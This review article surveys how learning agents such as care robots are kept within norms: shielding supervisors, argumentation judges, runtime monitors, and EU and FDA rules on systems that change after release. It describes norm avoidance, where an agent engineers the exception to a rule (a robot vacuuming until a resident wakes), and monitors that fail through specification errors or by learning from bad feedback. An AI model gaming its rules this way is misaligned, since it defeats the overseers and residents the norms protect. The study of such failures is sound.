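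The last two rows show how much this can hurt the player's results. The final set of norms makes winning impossible because some of the food lies in the forbidden areas. When only the power pellets were off limits, the player could still win but usually lost, because its policy had learned to walk over those pellets and did not account for the ban. When the supervisor removed the preferred move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, and the player could stay there until a ghost ate it. A care robot might similarly wait outside an off-limits bedroom all night because it had only learned the route through it.

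Queries took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most, and rarely involved more than 50 rules. Neufeld and colleagues expect the delay to matter more in larger environments.

This arrangement solves the problem of bad lessons, but it gives up part of what its advocates wanted from continued learning. The robot can get better at its job, while its norms stay the same until a person edits them. That is sensible for norms about emergencies and consent, but less so for small preferences that vary between residents. A home could leave those preferences to a learner and have a program check every update.

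### Advisors who argue about exceptions

In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, the agent learns to comply with norms whose application depends on context. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a program containing the arguments the stakeholder considers relevant. After the agent acts, a "judge" collects the avatars' arguments and decides whether an exception applied.

In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, but that the exemption lapses when they are off duty. The judge accepts any unattacked argument, rejects any that an accepted argument attacks, and repeats this with the rest. If the taxi is off duty, that fact defeats the exemption, so the norm stands and the judge reports a violation. If the taxi is working, the exemption defeats the norm.

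When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If the dispute remains unresolved, the judge treats the norm as not applying, which is a lenient default. For example, if a doctor and a resident's family disagreed about whether the robot should let the resident sleep, and neither ranked above the other, the robot could wake her without committing a violation.

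The agent learns to estimate the future reward and future violations of each action, and it considers violations first. Suppose reminding a resident during a visit has an expected reward of 1 and 0.4 expected violations, while reminding her afterwards has an expected reward of 0.8 and 0.02 expected violations. If the limit is 0.05 expected violations, the agent will wait until the visitors have left.

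Because these estimates take future steps into account, such an agent can learn to stay out of the corridor where the vegan Pac-Man got trapped. But it has to commit violations in training to learn what leads to them, and the estimates do not guarantee that it will avoid them later. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work. Changing the norms also makes the old estimates unreliable until the agent has trained again, whereas the supervisor in Neufeld and colleagues' work applies a new norm from the next step.

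Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about the exception to a norm instead of complying with it. For instance, a robot forbidden to remind a sleeping resident could vacuum outside her door until she woke up, then remind her without breaking the rule. Alcaraz considers it unrealistic to expect designers to prevent this by wording the rule better, because programmers have so often overlooked conceptual flaws.

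The Pac-Man experiments may contain a mild case of this. In one variant, the player could eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra rewards led it into situations where a violation was unavoidable. That may be right, but the ordinary vegan player ate 43 ghosts, and the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be due to chance.

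### Monitoring the agent as it works

Costantini doubts that checks before release are enough for an agent that learns, even if engineers repeat them after every change. Costantini gives the example of an agent that uses a limited resource such as water and must never let the supply fall below a threshold. Deliveries and withdrawals might occur in any sequence, so Costantini thinks checking in advance is hardly feasible and proposes that the agent monitor itself.

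The water example gives the general point weak support. If no one else draws on the supply, and the agent's rule is to withdraw water only when enough will remain, a short proof shows that no sequence of deliveries and withdrawals can take the supply below the threshold. The supply starts above the threshold, deliveries raise it, and the rule forbids any withdrawal that would take it below. The toy Pong proof covered endless games in much the same way. Monitoring is more clearly necessary when other people also use the water, or when learning may replace the withdrawal rule.

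Costantini proposes two mechanisms. The first, metarules, applies to single actions. Before acting, the agent looks for a rule that defines when the action is acceptable and another that defines when to block it. It goes ahead only if the acceptability rule (where there is one) succeeds and the blocking rule does not. The rules' conditions can include the context and the agent's role, so the same action may be acceptable in one setting and not in another.

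Temporal constraints apply to longer periods. The agent checks them at set intervals and carries out a repair if one fails. In a smart building, for example, the agent might check every ten minutes from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. that the temperature is between 19 and 21°C and, if it isn't, correct it using the cheapest energy source. A constraint can also start with one event and end with another. Such a constraint could express the care home's ban on repeating a reminder after a refusal, which VEPA's rules cannot.

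A metarule can prevent an action, but a temporal constraint only detects a violation at the next check. Costantini acknowledges that the water could run low between two checks, and suggests checking more often or raising the threshold. If the agent can use 5 litres a minute and checks every ten minutes, the threshold has to be 50 litres above the true minimum. Waking a resident has no such margin, because a repair cannot undo it. The agent also suspends its other activities during each check.

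A monitor can enforce the wrong behavior if its own specification contains an error. One of Costantini's constraints is meant to make the agent drop any goal that conflicts with the designer's intentions or that the user has not approved. The printed version uses "always" where it needs "never", so it requires such goals to exist. Under the paper's definition of a violation, the agent would keep the unapproved goals and drop the approved ones.

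Where the monitor sits also matters. Costantini builds the checks into the agent and lets the agent learn the definition of "ethical" that the checks use. Learned rules may then override behaviour that the designers built in. This could be an improvement if the designers overlooked something. But if the night staff have taught the robot not to call for help, a monitor that learned from the same feedback will classify its silence as ethical.

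### The law on systems that change after release

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that result from continued learning do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

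The maker of a care robot that counts as high-risk could therefore declare at the outset that the robot may adjust the timing of reminders within certain limits. Learned rules suit this because a solver can prove that each update stays within the limits. The Act does not require such a proof, and the maker could rely on tests instead.

Article 15 adds a duty to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A robot that stopped offering tablets to a resident who often refused them would have this problem, because it would get no new data on whether she would accept them. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's obligations, so a care home should be careful about rewriting the rules itself. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, including these provisions, to 2027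 and 2028.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to seek new authorisation before making a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. The FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes may be automatic and may differ between sites or patients. A robot that only reminds people to take tablets may fall outside these rules, but one that judges how urgent a dose is would be more likely to need authorisation.

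Both systems work best when a manufacturer can predict what will change, but the argument for continued learning relies partly on changes that nobody predicts. If the residents decide next year that the robot must never speak to them in front of visitors, the robot may need a new perception as well as a new rule, and neither will be in the plan. Under the AI Act, before making the change, the manufacturer would have to work out whether it affects the robot's compliance or intended purpose.
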